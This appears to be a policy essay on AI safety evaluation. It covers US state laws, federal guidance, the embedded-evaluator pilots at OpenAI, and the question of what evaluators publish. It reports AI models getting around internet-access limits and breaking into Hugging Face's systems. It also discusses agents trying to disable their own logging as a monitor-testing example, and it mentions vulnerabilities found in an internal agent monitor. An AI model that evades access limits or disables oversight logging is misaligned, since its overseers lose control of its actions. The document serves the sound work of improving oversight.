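California's law applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it requires only a summary of the assessments and their results, so a developer could probably comply without describing the harness, the budget or the rule for counting lost runs.

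The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to replicate them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, which has no such requirement. The future of all the state laws is uncertain because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

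At the federal level, NIST's centre CAISI (now CAISSI) writes voluntary guidance. On 24 November it opened another draft guide for comment until 22 February 2027, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A separate guide makes sense because studies of uplift, such as the trial with laboratory novices, need human participants and usually a comparison group, unlike the benchmark tests in NIST's January draft.

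### The September commitments

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes independent audits. Duball describes the approach as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord had no dates at first. In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The American law on clinical trial results at least set a deadline for reporting them.

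Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Supporters of embedding argue that tests of a finished model come too late and reveal too little. Their main example is from OpenAI's internal testing, when its models got around limits on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. A company's monitoring and its response to warnings also affect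 the risk, and outsiders can't observe either by sending prompts to a model.

Two early assessments suggest that embedding can work, at least on a small scale. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

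### What evaluators asked for and what one of them got

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets five minimum conditions. OpenAI's first agreements came two months later, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so readers can compare them with the Forum's conditions:

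| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, and no payment depends on their findings | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace, and approves the staff |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part | OpenAI chose four |
| Evaluators publish findings, subject to brief redaction for specific reasons, and can speak directly to the board | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information, and nothing about internal-only models may appear; a board committee gets the full version |
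| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Nothing announced |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Other researchers made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

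OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but a weak defence of Altman's original pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of the pledge.

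Some of OpenAI's terms would be worth copying. Transluce can publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. Apollo Research won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Ordinary safety reports seldom include these details. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software companies the same opportunity, and it is hard to object to as long as the delay has a fixed end.

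### Access without evidence

Even complete access wouldn't guarantee a useful result, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator could spend months inside a company and report only that its monitoring seemed adequate. Readers couldn't tell what the evaluator had looked at or what would have counted as inadequate.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches at least 95% of attempts by agents to switch off their own logging. Embedded evaluators who know how the monitor works stage 60 varied attempts, and the monitor catches 51. That is 85%, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 92%, so the claim is probably false for attempts of this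 kind. The evaluators needed inside access to design the attempts, but the result is evidence because it tests a specific claim against a count. They should register both the claim and the counting rule before the first attempt, as with any other evaluation.

Apollo Research adds that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Charnock and colleagues address the second problem by asking developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, publish a plan for adopting them, and report their progress. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

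### Three audiences

Some details of a safety evaluation should stay out of the public report. Canada's contribution to the AAIMES Network series describes three kinds. Test material about weapons or cyberattacks can be dangerous in itself. Descriptions of successful attacks on a model's safeguards can serve as instructions. And if test questions become public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, which makes the test useless.

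The Canadian guidance treats openness as the default and sorts readers into the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. In an invented example, a government institute tests whether an agent can find and correct errors in laboratory procedures for dangerous viruses. Developers saw 60 of the 100 tasks in earlier rounds. The agent attempts each task four times with its safeguards off. Two specialists also try to get the same help from the public version, with safeguards on.

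| | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Number, subject, how specialists wrote and checked them, two harmless examples | All 100 | The 60 it has already seen |
| Agent, harness, budget and grading | Everything except hazardous text in prompts and rubrics | Everything | Everything except rubrics for the 40 unseen tasks |
| Scores | 52% on the 60 tasks and 44% on the other 40, with intervals and all lost runs | Results for every task | Results for each of the 60, and the total for the 40 |
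| Transcripts | Causes of failure, with counts and edited extracts | All | Those for the 60 tasks |
| Safeguard test | The specialists got through after 31 hours; the developer has since fixed the flaw | The method, the prompts and the result of a retest | The method and prompts on the day of discovery |
| Independence | Who paid, who reviewed the report, and the reason for each redaction | The same, with the contract | The same |

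The developer gets the attack first because it has to fix the flaw, but it doesn't get the 40 unseen tasks, because it could use them in training. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the institute needs an agreement that the developer will not store those tasks or train on them.

Reporting the two scores separately lets readers look for signs that the developer trained on the tasks it had seen. Here the gap is 8 percentage points. If the correlation between runs on a task is 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −8 to 24 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The institute would need about eight times as many tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, and even then the gap might exist because the unseen tasks are harder.

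Very little of the information a reader needs to interpret a score is dangerous to publish. Confidence intervals, counts of crashed runs and model snapshot dates would not help anyone build a weapon. A developer that withholds them on safety grounds should have to explain the danger, at least to a trusted body.

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Fuller reports would take little extra time, because most of what they should contain is already in the evaluators' logs and checking it takes hours. The time required is a stronger objection to embedded assessments. Apollo Research's pilot will occupy six people for four months, whereas METR's first assessment took one person three weeks. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company to reduce the burden. Legislators can also limit the duty to the largest developers, as California did. Agreeing on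 access in advance would avoid some of the delay, particularly after an incident, when evaluators would otherwise spend the first days negotiating.

A fixed checklist invites developers to satisfy only its wording. The Canadian guidance warns that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming, and this has happened in medicine, where some researchers ticked items that their papers didn't meet. But gaming a disclosure rule does less harm than gaming a benchmark, because a developer that reports its token limit only to comply has still disclosed it. The greater danger is vague or false entries. Auditors can deter these by checking a random sample of entries against the logs, and Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments among the options for embedded evaluators.

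Rules could also lock in today's methods just as better ones appear. This is a serious worry because agent evaluation changes quickly, and a law that required a particular harness or benchmark would probably be out of date within a year. The best solution is to require facts about the method but leave the choice of method open. The EU code avoids the problem differently, by naming qualities such as external validity. These will last but will be harder to enforce, because experts can disagree about whether a test resembles real use, while anyone can see that a report omits its budget. Regulators could combine the two approaches by putting lasting principles in the law and keeping a separate list of required facts that they can revise every year.

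Developers have legitimate secrets, including training methods and plans for unreleased models. The AI Evaluator Forum accepts redactions for intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also covers "other non-public information", which could include almost anything an embedded evaluator sees. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators keep control of the text and state whether a redaction matters to the conclusions. California's law lets developers redact trade secrets but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. These rules would protect most secrets without letting a developer quietly remove a bad result.

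OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify, since the risks of internal use are a main reason for embedding evaluators. Delaying publication until the model's release, with a fixed latest date in case the model is never released, would protect the company's plans while withholding less from readers.

Conflicts of interest are the hardest problem, because someone has to pay the evaluators and the developer controls their access. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) calls for market-rate pay that never depends on the outcome, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company being evaluated. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one source of pressure but makes Transluce more dependent on other funders.

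Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers, and its donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Rules can close those gaps, but Bak-Coleman also argues that evaluators may soften their findings so that the company will invite them back. This is harder to address because no disclosure form will reveal it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

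One way to reduce the pressure on evaluators is to stop developers from choosing them. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign evaluators and guarantee them access for a fixed term. An evaluator that published an unwelcome result would then keep its funding and access. The public body might have its own reasons to favour or punish a company, so it would have to publish how it assigns evaluators.
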